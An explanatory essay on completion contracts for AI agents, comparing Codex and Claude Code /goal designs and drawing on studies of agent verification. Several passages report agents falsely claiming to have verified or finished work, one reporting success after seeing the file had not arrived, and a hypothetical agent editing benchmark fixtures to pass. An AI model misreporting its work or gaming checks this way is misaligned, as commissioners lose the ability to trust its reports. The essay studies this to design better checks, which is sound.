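# Completion contracts for creative and exploratory agent tasks

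## What a completion contract is

A completion contract states what must be true before an AI agent's task counts as done, what evidence must show it, and when the agent should stop if it cannot finish. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, a file system or a code runner. The term "completion contract" comes from *Using Goals in Codex*, OpenAI's guide to one feature of Codex, its programming agent.

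Completion contracts suit programming because programmers already have pass-or-fail tests to settle whether the work is done. No such test exists for a short story or a search through old papers. People give agents those tasks too, and the agent still has to stop at some point. For these tasks, it is much harder to say who should decide when the agent stops and how far to trust a verdict of "done".

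A completion contract covers one piece of work. Meeting it doesn't show that the agent performs well in general, and an agent that succeeds on 95 tasks in 100 may have failed on this one.

### Why something has to start the next turn

OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page of the Codex manual, describes how agents work in turns. A person sends an instruction, and the software passes it to the model. The model's output names an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The software carries out the action and calls the model again with the result. This repeats until the model produces a reply instead of another action, which ends the turn and returns control to the person.

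A single turn can include many actions, but the model's own output ends it, and the task may not be finished. For example, the agent may have tried one fix and reported on it. A user who is present then types something like "keep going" or "run the benchmark again", and OpenAI treats a string of such messages as the sign that a user needs a Goal. If no user is present, something else has to determine whether another turn starts, such as a clock, a script, the working model itself or a second model. That determines the length of a run, meaning one continuous attempt at one task from instruction to stop.

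### From a shell script to a product feature

The crudest rule is to start another turn every time. In July 2025 the programmer Geoff Huntley published a one-line shell script that repeatedly feeds the same instruction file to a coding agent, with no exit condition. He called it Ralph Wiggum, and the technique became known as the Ralph loop. Thoughtworks' *Ralph loop* (2026) describes each pass as beginning with a fresh context window (the text a model can take in at one time). The agent picks a task from a written specification and implements it, then the loop restarts. The hope is that the code will converge on the specification after enough passes.

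Only a person can end such a loop, and the timing matters. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls Huntley telling a meetup about "overbaking", in which a loop left running too long adds odd things to the program, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Dex, a developer, also used the loop to bring a messy code base into line with a document of coding standards. He checked on it after six hours, found that the agent claimed to be finished, and stopped it. His colleagues mostly liked the result but never merged it, because the rest of the code had changed in the meantime. In a less successful experiment, he had one loop write the specifications for a personal productivity tool and a second loop build it, and read neither the specifications nor the code. The output "sucked", and the specifications were far from what he wanted. He concluded, among other things, that people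 who are iterating or exploring probably don't want Ralph.

Anthropic released a plugin version in December 2025, built on a stop hook, which is code that runs whenever the agent is about to stop. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI added a /goal command to the command-line version of Codex. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described it as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop, which ends when the agent evaluates the goal as complete or uses up its token budget (tokens are the small units of text that models read and write). Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) lists a command of the same name among that week's additions to Claude Code, its coding agent. OpenAI moved its version out of experimental status on 21 May, as the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported. Within about a month, both companies had given the loop a way to end by itself, but they differed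 in who decides when it ends.

### Codex Goals: the working model audits itself

OpenAI recommends that a Goal define six things. In its standard example, the user wants the p95 latency of an online shop's checkout page to be below 120 milliseconds while every correctness test still passes. The p95 latency is the time within which the service answers 95 of every 100 requests.

| Part | What it fixes | In the checkout example |
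|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | p95 latency below 120 ms |
| Verification surface | The test, measurement or document that proves it | The checkout benchmark |
| Constraints | What must not get worse | The correctness tests keep passing |
| Boundaries | The files, tools and data the agent may use | The checkout service, the benchmark's fixtures and related tests |
| Iteration policy | How the agent picks its next step | After each attempt, record the change, the measurement and the next experiment to try |
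| Blocked stop condition | When to give up and report | The benchmark cannot run, or no valid path remains; report the attempts, the evidence, the obstacle and the input needed |

Once the user has typed the Goal, Codex stores it with the current thread (its word for a session) and starts work. Suppose the first few changes reduce latency from 180 ms to 135 ms and the turn ends. Before starting another turn by itself, Codex checks that the thread is idle, no user message is waiting, no other work is pending, and the Goal is still active and within budget. If so, it inserts a hidden message and the model takes another turn.

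That hidden message is the main way the contract constrains the model. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a reading of the Codex source code by the blogger 60ke, reproduces its text. The message repeats the objective, gives the number of tokens used and left, and requires an audit before any claim of success. The model has to treat completion as unproven, derive concrete requirements from the objective and compare each with the actual state of the files. It may not shrink the objective to fit what it has done so far. The audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". The model may declare the Goal blocked only after the same obstacle has come up in three consecutive turns.

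In the checkout case, a reading of 135 ms fails the audit, so work continues. A reading of 115 ms also fails if a correctness test fails. If the benchmark will not run, the model must report that obstacle and may not declare success. When the audit succeeds, the model calls a tool that marks the Goal complete. According to 60ke, the model can use that tool to set only the statuses complete and blocked, while the user or the system controls pausing and resuming. If the budget runs out first, the software marks the Goal budget-limited and prompts the model to summarise and wrap up. OpenAI states explicitly that reaching the budget is not the same as completing the objective. To prevent idle looping, Codex does not start another automatic turn after one with no tool calls.

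This audit is demanding, yet it is done by the same model that did the work, in the same conversation. The model can open any file and rerun any command, but any misunderstanding of the task it formed while working carries over into the audit.

### Claude Code's /goal: a second model reads the transcript

Anthropic instead has a separate model decide whether the work is done. As *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, the user types /goal and a condition, such as that all tests in a certain folder pass and the lint step (an automatic check for sloppy code) is clean. The condition is also the first instruction, so Claude starts work at once. Each time Claude finishes a turn, the software sends the condition and the whole conversation to the separate model, which is smaller and faster and by default comes from Anthropic's Haiku line. That model returns one of three verdicts with a short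 reason.

If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. A verdict of "met" clears the goal and records it in the transcript as achieved. A verdict of "impossible" means the evaluator thinks the condition can't be satisfied, and it clears the goal and records a failure. The user can also clear the goal at any time, and certain errors that only the user can fix, such as an empty credit balance, clear it too. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, the software stops the loop and returns control to the user with the goal still set.

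The evaluator has access only to the conversation and does not run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. "All tests pass" works because Claude runs the tests and the result appears in the transcript. A condition that works over many turns usually has one measurable end state, a stated way to prove it, such as a named command that finishes without an error, and any constraints that matter, such as leaving the other test files unmodified.

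The Codex auditor can inspect everything but is not independent, while Anthropic's small evaluator model starts fresh but depends on the worker for all its evidence. If the agent ran the tests on an outdated copy of the code, a Codex audit could find the problem by inspecting the files, though the model might not check. Anthropic's evaluator could find it only if the transcript showed that the copy was outdated. Neither company's documentation gives error rates, so it is unclear which design fails less often.

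In a third arrangement, no model judges whether the work is done. Claude Code users can write their own stop hook that runs a script after every turn, and the script's result determines whether the work is done. This requires a condition that a mechanical check can show to be true or false of the result, such as "p95 below 120 ms on this benchmark". Such a condition may be called a completion predicate. With the two /goal commands, a model gives the verdict even when such a predicate exists. It reads the number the benchmark prints and concludes that the work is done.

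### Directing, ending and certifying

A completion contract has three functions, and both products use a single piece of text for at least two of them. OpenAI states that the goal text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria.

A completion contract's first job is to direct the work. The agent pursues whatever the contract names, but it may pursue some parts harder than others. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits hunts for bugs in heavily audited open-source projects. When the firm's engineers asked for bugs and high coverage in the same goal, the agent optimised the two unevenly, so they now give each agent a single outcome. Agents also came back more than once with "no bugs found". The engineers treat that answer as an intermediate result and write into the goal that the agent should persist.

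The second job is to end the run, even if it has achieved nothing. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a team whose four-agent research system had no stop condition or budget. Two of the agents were stuck in a loop of clarification requests for eleven days, and the bill was $47,000.

The contract's third job is to certify the result. The commissioner (the person who asked for the work and will use it) relies on this certification afterwards. An "achieved" entry in a transcript means that the work meets the agreed standard, which the commissioner can't infer just from the agent having stopped.

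Ye and Tan keep ending and certifying apart in their formal definition. Their contract has seven components: inputs, outputs, the agent's permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. Each success criterion φᵢ is a measurable condition with a weight wᵢ, and the contract counts as fulfilled when

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

where 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not, and θ is a threshold fixed in advance. Termination conditions end the contract whether or not the sum ever gets there. A contract therefore finishes in exactly one of four states: fulfilled, violated (it overran a resource budget), expired (it ran out of time) or terminated (someone cancelled it). Only the first certifies anything.

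Under the formula, if the latency target has a weight of 0.7, the correctness tests have a weight of 0.3, and θ is 0.7, a fast checkout that charges customers the wrong amount fulfils the contract. OpenAI's version of the example treats the tests as a constraint that must be met however fast the checkout is. With these weights, the formula has the same effect only if θ is above 0.7, so that meeting the latency target alone is not enough.

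Mixing the two jobs can also produce a misleading certificate. Anthropic suggests limiting a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Taken literally, "the tests pass, or stop after 20 turns" is satisfied at the twentieth turn even if the tests fail, and an evaluator that reads it this way would return "met". The run ends as it should, but anyone who later sees the goal listed as achieved, and does not read the reason beside it, may think the tests passed. Codex avoids this confusion by giving an exhausted budget its own state.

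### Three ways of getting it wrong

Certification can go wrong on the agent's side or on the contract's. The agent makes a false completion claim when it says a task is done and it is not. The contract produces a false acceptance when it marks work as "done" that should have been refused, and a false rejection when it marks work as "not done" that should have been accepted.

All three can occur in the checkout example. An agent makes a false completion claim if it reports success without rerunning the benchmark while latency is still 135 ms. A false rejection could occur if a busy test machine measured 124 ms for a service that would normally run at 112 ms. A false acceptance is possible because the boundaries in the table above let the agent use the benchmark's fixtures (the fixed data it runs on), and the Goal doesn't forbid changing them. An agent that cut the sample shopping basket from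 forty items to one might well get below 120 ms with every correctness test passing. Both conditions would then be true as written, but the shop's customers would wait as long as before.

In Codex, the model's own completion mark is the verdict, so a false completion claim made through the tool is automatically accepted. Claude Code separates the claim from the verdict, so a small evaluator model can still return "not yet met" when the worker claims success. This protects against unsupported claims, but it does little against the shrunken basket unless the evaluator detects the edit in the transcript and rejects it.

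A false rejection usually adds a turn, after which the evaluator checks again, but a false acceptance ends the run with no further check. Each check of unfinished work is another chance for a false acceptance, so an error rate that seems harmless for a single check may be too high for a long run. If an evaluator wrongly accepts unfinished work with probability p at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2 percent and n = 30, that is about 45 percent. Real checks are not independent, because the evaluator rereads mostly the same conversation each time, so the true figure could be much lower.

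### Three tasks, and a vague finish line

Three tasks serve as running examples. Task A is to get the checkout page's p95 latency below 120 ms with all tests passing. Task B is to write a 3,000-word short story for a magazine the commissioner names. Task C is to explore an archive of a town's old letters and report what is worth knowing.

Some of OpenAI's six parts are easy to write for B. The boundaries could allow the agent to read back issues and the magazine's guidelines for contributors, and some constraints, such as length and file format, are also easy to set. The iteration policy could be to note the weakest scene after each draft and rewrite it. The first two rows are harder to fill in. The outcome is something like "a story good enough for this magazine", and no test, benchmark or command output proves that. A script can count 3,000 words, but a word count is only a minimum condition,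 meaning that acceptable work must meet it but meeting it isn't enough to make the work good.

A script could check some of the work in Task C, but not whether the agent found what matters. It could confirm that the agent opened every letter and that every quotation in the report matches its source. An agent could pass both checks by accurately summarizing two thousand remarks about the weather, and still miss the one letter that shows who really paid for the bridge. The commissioner could not have asked for that letter in the contract because nobody knew it was there.

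OpenAI's guide to Goals covers research as well as programming, with an attempt to reproduce a finance paper as the worked example. OpenAI warns, "Do not use a Goal when the finish line is vague," and gives "Make this better" as an instruction that supplies no reliable completion condition. For goals that are hard to define, it suggests starting in planning mode, or having Codex interview the user and draft a goal with clear success criteria. That is sensible when the commissioner has a finish line in mind but has not yet put it into words. It may not be enough for the story and the letters, because the commissioner can answer every question honestly and still have no condition that separates a good result from a poor one, while the agent still needs to know when to stop.

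## Why checkable conditions suit coding and some research

The commissioner of the checkout work can rely on a verdict of "done" without reading the code, because four premises hold, or nearly hold, for that task:

1. Someone can state the acceptable result before work starts.
2. Checking the result costs much less than producing it.
3. The evidence does not depend on the agent's word.
4. Work that passes the check is good.

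A contract fails differently depending on which premise is missing. If nobody can state the result, the contract can't be written. If checks take too much time or computation, they can't run after every turn. If the agent supplies the evidence, work it falsely claims is complete gets accepted. If the check leaves out something the commissioner needs, bad work can be accepted even when the agent reports honestly.

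### Stating the result before the work starts

The owner of the online shop can ask for a p95 latency below 120 ms without knowing which code change will achieve it. The contract specifies the result but not the method, though deciding how broad to make the goal takes some care. OpenAI warns that "fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow, since the fault could be in another component that the checkout depends on. "Improve the whole system" is too broad to audit. OpenAI prefers a Goal between the two, which is to make the checkout tests pass without changing how the service behaves towards other programs.

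Researchers don't know their findings in advance, so OpenAI sets the standard of evidence in advance instead. Its worked example is a reproduction of *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood. Hedging means making trades that offset the risk of something one already holds. *Deep Hedging* examines whether neural networks can learn hedges that match those of conventional mathematical models, including when each trade costs money.

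A Goal to reproduce the paper, with no further detail, leaves open which results matter, what counts as reproducing them, and what to do about missing material. In OpenAI's stronger version, Codex must attempt every headline result, verify the outputs and end with a report. The report must separate the mechanics Codex reproduced, the trained results it could only approximate, the exact replays it could not do, and the remaining uncertainty.

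Codex separated the headline claims from the supporting ones, matched them to the available evidence, and rebuilt the parts it could test locally. It reproduced a reference price under the Heston model (a standard model of markets in which volatility itself varies), trained new hedging strategies and redrew the main charts. It could not replay the original experiment exactly, because the paper does not supply the random seeds, the simulated price paths used in training or the saved networks. OpenAI shows what one entry in the final report could look like, for the claim that deep hedging approximates the Heston hedge when trading is free:

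| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Route | Rebuilt mechanics, comparison with a reference hedge, newly trained network |
| Evidence | Comparison of prices, plus redrawn histograms and surface plots of the hedge |
| Status | Close, but not an exact match |
| What stays uncertain | The paper supplies no random seeds, simulated price paths or saved networks |

The person who commissioned a report like this can check it without knowing whether deep hedging works. They can confirm that every headline claim has an entry, that the evidence named in each entry exists, and that rerunning the price check gives the number in the report. A script could do much of that. The audit can therefore count as done even if several of the claims it examines remain unresolved.

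Codex chooses the status labels itself, and OpenAI's example sets no numerical limit on "close", so Codex could label a result too generously. A stricter contract might require a reproduced price to fall within one percent of the published one. The approach also needs a list of claims to work through, which an existing paper provides but the town's old letters in Task C do not. OpenAI offers the case as a demonstration and reports no outside review of the result.

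### Checking more cheaply than doing

An agent under a completion contract may need checking dozens of times, so the effort each check takes matters a great deal. That effort varies widely between tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei explains that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, which he calls asymmetry of verification. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only moments to check. Writing the code for a site like Instagram takes a team years, but anyone can check in a few minutes whether the site works.

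Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, which Wei calls near-symmetry. Adding two 900-digit numbers is an example. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and a hypothesis that a scientist proposes in a minute can take years to test.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. A competition maths problem is easy to mark with an answer key, and a programming exercise is easy to mark with thorough tests, as on the practice site Leetcode. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", Wei points out that a list of famous players would help, but many answers would still take work to verify.

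If a check takes S hours to build and c hours to run, running it n times takes S + nc hours in total. The shop already has its benchmark and its tests, so S is close to zero and c is a few minutes of machine time. For the short story, an editor who reads a draft in fifteen minutes would need seven and a half hours to read thirty drafts. She could read only the last draft, but then the agent could no longer use the contract to decide after each turn whether to continue.

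Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. The task has an objective right answer, each check takes seconds, a checker can test many candidate answers at once, the result tracks true quality with little noise, and the score is continuous, so it ranks answers instead of just passing or failing them. He was writing about training, and his "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly argued in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced that a model can practise a task if it can start again from scratch, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for success.

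This "law" is a rule of thumb, since Wei argues for it from the history of deep learning and does not measure the proportion. A contract for a single run doesn't need to check thousands of answers at once, as training does, and a yes or no is enough to end the run. A continuous score is still useful because it gives the agent evidence of progress, such as a drop in latency from 180 ms to 135 ms.

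If Wei is right, agents will do best on exactly the tasks that contracts can check. People who see an agent do well under a contract may then expect too much of it on other tasks. Wei separately requires that a check's result track true quality. A check can be fast, easy to run and repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

### Agents often report work they have not finished

A coding agent can run the tests itself, but its reports can still be inaccurate. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several models in several harnesses (a harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, returns errors and decides when a run stops). They inspected every failure of one pairing, the model Kimi K3 in the harness openJiuwen, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The agent failed 45 of them. In 35 of those failures it ended with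 a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement.

These claims may have been honest mistakes. No harness in the study gave the agent the grader's acceptance test, so the agent had to build its own. In one task, the agent had to design an 8-bit game console whose video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. Kimi K3 made repairs that cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold. It then compared frame 60 from its model of the console with frame 40 from the actual design, got a mismatch of zero, and reported pixel-perfect output. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In another harness, Kimi K3 fixed the remaining defect, reached zero mismatch, and passed.

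openJiuwen prompts the model to check all requirements again before it finishes. The prompt fired on 54 of the 63 tasks, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs that Li and colleagues read. In the console task the model spent seven more turns rechecking with the same faulty comparison. This is a bad sign for designs in which the working model audits itself, as in Codex, although Codex uses a different prompt and the number of matched pairs was small. The study also can't say what share of completion claims is false, since the 35 reports all come from failed tasks, and the same pairing passed the other 18.

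Agents can also make the opposite mistake and fail to notice that they have finished. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured both mistakes with agents that control a body in a simulated house. The agent gets only first-person camera images, with no signal that an action worked, and has to end each episode with a report such as "success" or "the lamp is on". The researchers scored every episode twice:

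- W is 1 if the goal actually holds in the simulated house at the end, and 0 otherwise.
- B is 1 only if W is 1 and the agent's last action was a report that matches the state of the house.

They ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes, split evenly between eight kinds of task. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4 percent of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9 percent, but on B Doubao scored 37.1 percent and InternVL 17.4 percent. InternVL often reached the goal and then kept moving until its steps ran out.

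A model can have a small gap between W and B and still make unreliable reports. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was only 4.1 points because it rarely reached the goal and so had few successes to miss, but it made false reports in 69.9 percent of episodes. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65 to 88 percent of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. The researchers can't tell whether these models misjudged the scene or reported success to get out of the task. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the rates may be out of date. A coding agent that can run tests also gets much better feedback than these agents did.

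Counting should be an easier case, because the finish line is just a number. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked agents to collect 10, 25, 50 or 100 distinct items from real code repositories. A hidden verifier counted a run as complete only if

valid_count ≥ N

where N is the number requested and valid_count is the number of distinct items the verifier had accepted. The researchers call the ability to keep going until this holds quantitative goal persistence. An agent that claimed to be done with valid_count below N had made a false completion claim.

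With GPT-5.4 in the LangGraph agent framework, the ordinary setup succeeded on 17 percent of 36 tasks. Adding a gate that kept the run from ending before the count was reached raised this to only 22 percent. The gate stopped false claims from ending the run, but the agent kept resubmitting the same items. Software that also tracked past submissions and search pages raised success to 78 percent. In a second set of tasks, where each item needed a small edit or answer, the ordinary and gated setups completed no tasks with any of three models, while tracking raised success to 25–50 percent.

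Commercial products had similar trouble with tasks that had many items. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 solved many of the tasks with 50 items, but each condition succeeded on only 3 of the 9 tasks with 100 items. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help. A gate can keep a contract from certifying unfinished work, but getting the agent to finish is a separate problem.

### Taking the verdict away from the agent

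One remedy is to let the agent propose completion and have a program decide. Liu (2026) describes a version called evidence-carrying termination in *When May an Agent Stop?*. Before the run, someone other than the agent writes down which answers the task requires, which dates and entities they must cover, and which calculations are allowed. During the run, the software records every tool call and its result. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that lists the value of each required answer, the records that support it, and the calculation that connects them.

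Suppose the agent has to report a shop's total sales for March. Its certificate might give a total of $41,200, cite four records of weekly sales and name addition as the calculation. A deterministic program then checks the certificate in this order:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this record of tool calls.
2. Every required answer is present.
3. Each cited record exists, and the tool call behind it succeeded.
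4. The records cover the right shop and the right month.
5. The contract allows the calculation, and repeating it gives the stated total.

If any check fails, the program returns "continue" with a reason. An agent that used a week from April would fail the fourth check, and one that miscopied the total would fail the fifth.

Liu first tested the program on 288 snapshots of synthetic tasks into which he had inserted faults, such as a missing answer or an altered value. It approved none of them, while a stopping check he took from existing agent software approved 252. A language model that read the full record wrongly approved 56, but it also rejected half of the 36 faultless snapshots. In a second experiment, agents started from unfinished work and could continue it. Liu's method ended none of 66 runs prematurely, while the existing software ended 40 of 66 too early. Liu's method also completed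 slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 compared with 92. It cost about a quarter of a cent more per run on average.

The perfect score on the snapshots mostly confirms that Liu's program works as specified, because he designed the faults to break the rules it enforces. Three kinds of fault that he held back for the second experiment also produced no premature endings in 18 runs. Those faults violated the contract too, though, and real agents may fail in ways that nobody has thought to rule out.

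In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) used a live data service instead of synthetic tasks. In their execution-grounded completion contracts, a person or a management system sets a condition on the state of the service, a start time, a deadline, the responsible party and what to do after a failure. A separate program then monitors the service directly, without using the agent's report as evidence or showing the agent its results.

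One task was to copy a file to another storage site within 30 seconds. The program checked the site every three seconds, and the contract was fulfilled if the copy reached the expected size in time. A second task was to delete a file from every site. Seven models attempted each task eight times, for 56 runs per task. The researchers compared the program's verdicts with four simpler ways of deciding whether the work was done.

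| Basis for the decision | Copying: failures accepted (of 23) | Copying: successes not accepted (of 33) | Deletion: failures accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No error or health alarm from the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

In 20 of the 21 false reports about copying, the agent had checked something before it claimed success. Six times it saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway. Five times it took the successful submission of a transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and four times it mistook the size of the whole folder for the size of the file. In most of the other reports, the copy did arrive, but too late.

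The model that read the transcript resembles the evaluator in Claude Code's /goal, which also gets only the conversation. It accepted no unsuccessful attempts, but it also didn't accept 20 of the 33 successful copies or any of the 40 successful deletions. Some of its outputs were unreadable and counted as undecided. These numbers aren't an error rate for /goal, because the prompts and tasks differ from Anthropic's, but they show that a cautious judge with only a transcript may fail to accept a lot of finished work.

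Orzechowski and colleagues also ran new trials in which a run could end as done only if the program accepted it. If an attempt failed, the software either sent the agent back with the correct target or waited and checked again. Of 112 copying trials, 109 ended with an accepted completion and three were explicitly marked as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109. For the two models whose costs the researchers could track, spending on model calls rose by between 5 and 17 percent, so independent evidence can be cheap when the service exposes its state.

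Showing the agent the contract also helps, but it does not replace the independent check. In a separate comparison, agents that received the exact target, the condition and the deadline missed the contract in 8 of 56 runs, down from 23. They still reported success in six of those eight.

Both methods guarantee only what the stated condition covers. Independent checking removes the agent's opinion from the verdict, but someone still has to choose the right condition. Orzechowski and colleagues check a copied file's size but not its contents, so a corrupted file of the right length would pass. Liu's program would approve a March sales total that included refunded sales if the contract didn't require subtracting refunds. It also relies on the software that records the tool calls, and if that software falsified its records, the false evidence could be fully consistent. In the checkout example,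 an independent program that ran the benchmark would approve the service with the shrunken shopping basket unless the contract also fixed the basket's size.

### Passing tests is not the same as being usable

Programmers choose their conditions carefully and write tests for them, so software is a good field for checking whether work that passes its tests is also good. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent passed the human developers' tests, which it never saw, 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's reviewers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could be merged into the projects' code without substantial extra work.

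Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults such as brittle or unreadable code. One got the core function wrong in a way the tests didn't catch. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch, so the agent's work still had value, but whoever commissioned it would have been wrong to treat it as finished.

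Four submissions are too few for a reliable rate, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers. Both projects are mature and have high standards that a small private program might not need. METR used a simple harness and a model that is now old.

A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addresses some of these objections. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects that AI companies have long used to compare coding agents, with fixes graded by running tests. Four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would not have merged roughly half of the PRs that passed the tests. That share varied by model,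 from half to two-thirds, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*.

Maintainers sometimes reject good human work too, so METR included human-written contributions as a baseline and adjusted for this inconsistency. daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, reports an average gap of 24 percentage points between the test score and the maintainers' merge rate. The maintainers rejected contributions for poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the core function.

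By the maintainers' standard, then, about half of the "done" results from a contract that required only passing tests would have been false acceptances. That rate applies to agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and today's agents may do better. METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. But a completion contract that ends the run as soon as the tests pass also prevents that revision.

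Tests can also be too strict. Many of the tests in such benchmarks come from the pull request that originally fixed the problem, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that they were meant to validate that specific change. Such a test might require the exact wording of an error message and reject a correct fix that words it differently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A contract that reuses tests from an old solution can have the same problem and keep an agent working on a fix that was already correct.

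A commissioner can write some of what the maintainers want into the contract. One tool can check whether the code is formatted correctly, and another can measure how much of it the tests exercise. For documentation, OpenAI suggests replacing "write docs for this feature" with a Goal that names the topics and examples to cover, and requires the page to build and every command on it to match the current program. An agent could meet all of those conditions and still write a page that doesn't help readers understand the feature. METR gives documentation as an example of work that test cases can't easily judge, and the same goes for whether code will be easy to maintain.

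## Why creative and exploratory tasks resist checkable conditions

An exploratory task can still have a completion contract. OpenAI recommends Goals for tasks with a clear finish line but an uncertain path, and its examples include bug hunts in which the agent has to reproduce the bug. Nobody can predict which files the agent will read or how many dead ends it will follow, but once it finds an input that crashes the program, anyone can run the program on that input to confirm the crash.

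### An open path and an open end

A task has an open path if nobody knows in advance which steps will lead to the result. It has an open end if nobody can state in advance a condition that separates acceptable from unacceptable results.

The search for a counterexample in mathematics has an open path but not an open end. Suppose someone claims that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The claim holds for the first forty values. An agent looking for an exception might try algebra, or work through the numbers one by one. If it returns n = 40, the check takes one line:

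40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 × 41

The commissioner could have written this contract without knowing the answer. It would still need a budget, because an agent that tries a million values without finding an exception hasn't shown that there is none.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder example. In its software, a manager writes a small contract for the next subtask, an executor carries it out with a fresh context, and an auditor with read-only access inspects the result. In one task, the agent had a compiled program that produced an image and had to write a C program that produced a matching image under strict constraints. Text strings in the file, pixel statistics and traces of machine code gave hints, but none proved that the work was finished, so the software kept them as established facts while the task stayed open. At the end, the auditor checked that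 the new program compiled and met the size limit. It also checked that the program still produced an equivalent image after the original had been removed from the machine, so that an agent could not pass by calling the original.

Ma and colleagues present this case as evidence that their method supports exploratory tasks. However, only the path was exploratory, because the end point was fixed from the start.

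Their method did less well when the agent could not tell what would count as correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line tasks described above, the method raised success in system administration from 59 to 89 percent of 27 attempts. An auditor can easily inspect an installed program or a running service. On tasks tagged "data science", success fell from six of nine attempts to three. Nine attempts are too few to show that the method does harm, but Ma and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the drop. Some of these tasks depend on hidden thresholds or scoring conventions, and if the manager misreads the task, the result can be "a confidently verified wrong answer".

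A clearer instruction would have helped there, because the graders had a definite standard that the agent couldn't see. In an open-ended task, the commissioner has no hidden standard to disclose. For example, an agent working with the town's old letters might be asked to "find out who owned the mill in 1840", which has a checkable end because a dated deed would settle it. Task C asks for whatever is worth knowing in the letters, so it has no checkable end.

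Five features of creative and exploratory tasks could explain why it is hard to write checkable completion conditions for them. Many different results are acceptable, quality depends on who judges it, the criteria form during the work, nobody can describe a new result beforehand, and nothing in the work itself marks when it is finished. Each explanation faces a reasonable objection, and some of the objections succeed.

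### Many different results are acceptable

A completion predicate divides all possible results into those it accepts and those it rejects, and the commissioner can make the accepted set as large as they like. The checkout contract accepts every version of the code that is fast enough and passes the tests, and there are endlessly many of those. So the lack of a single correct short story doesn't by itself rule out a predicate for Task B, where the magazine might be equally happy with a comedy or a ghost story.

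This objection succeeds completely. Variety costs the contract nothing, provided that someone can describe where the boundary lies. Let A be the set of results that the contract accepts and G the set that the commissioner would consider good. Then

- the false acceptances are the results in A but not in G
- the false rejections are the results in G but not in A

A contract works well when both groups are small, however large G is. The checkout contract comes close, at least if nobody tampers with the benchmark.

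It's easy to write checks for a sonnet that accept a very different set of poems from the good ones. A sonnet traditionally has fourteen lines, a set rhyme scheme and, in English, five beats to the line. A script can count lines, look up rhymes in a pronunciation dictionary and make a fair guess at the beats. Almost every poem that passes those checks would be dull or meaningless. The checks would also reject at least three of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, because Sonnet 99 has fifteen lines, Sonnet 126 has twelve, and Sonnet 145 has only four beats to the line.

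An editor could widen A by adding a clause for each kind of story she likes, but only for the kinds she has thought of. She lacks a short description of G, and the other four features help explain why.

### Quality depends on who judges

Two good editors can read the same story and disagree about whether to print it. A contract can avoid the disagreement by naming one of them to decide. Anyone can check the condition "the magazine's fiction editor accepts the story" by asking her. A script could also check whether she has clicked an "accept" button, but she would still have to judge the story.

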